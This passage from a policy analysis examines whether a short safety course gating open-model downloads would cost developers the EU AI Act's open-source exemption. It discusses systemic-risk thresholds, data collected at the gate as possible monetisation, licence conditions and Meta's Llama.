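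A developer that meets these conditions does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or the Article 53 documentation for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Many of the models that a safety education requirement would cover are therefore exempt from the existing duty most like it, although the public information about use may partly replace that duty.

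The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which include the most capable ones. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, and the Commission can designate other models. A model that works unsupervised for days would quite possibly qualify. Losing the exemption is therefore a concern mainly for smaller models that are unusually good at acting as agents, and for any rule that applies to every download.

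For those models, a simple gate is probably legally safe. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI allow reasonable safety and security measures around access, such as verifying users, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly. A five-minute course that anyone can retake is less of an obstacle than an identity check. The course would be harder to defend if it were available only in English, or if the developer rejected people because of their nationality.

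The information a gate collects could cause more trouble than the course. A model that the developer monetises does not qualify, and the Act's preamble treats some uses of personal data as a form of payment. It makes an exception for data used exclusively to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Keeping email addresses to warn people about a security flaw probably falls within that exception, but passing job titles and company names to a sales team does not. If the host kept the records and gave developers only totals, as suggested earlier, developers could much more easily show that nobody was trading access for data.

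A licence that made every repackager add the same gate would be riskier, because it would restrict how people distribute the model. The Commission's guidelines accept some conditions on distribution, such as giving credit to the developer, but a duty to run a course is a much bigger demand. If a law imposed the gate on hosts instead, the licence could stay the same. The EU could also state in the law that a compulsory safety course does not affect the exemption.

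A developer that lost the exemption could still release its model, but it would have to write the documentation that other developers of general-purpose models already provide. Some of this would overlap with the material for a good course. It would be little extra work for Alibaba or Google, but a team of two might drop the gate or not release the model in Europe. Meta's Llama would not be open source under the Act even without its download gate, because its licence also requires very large companies to ask for permission, and the guidelines do not accept limits based on the number of users.
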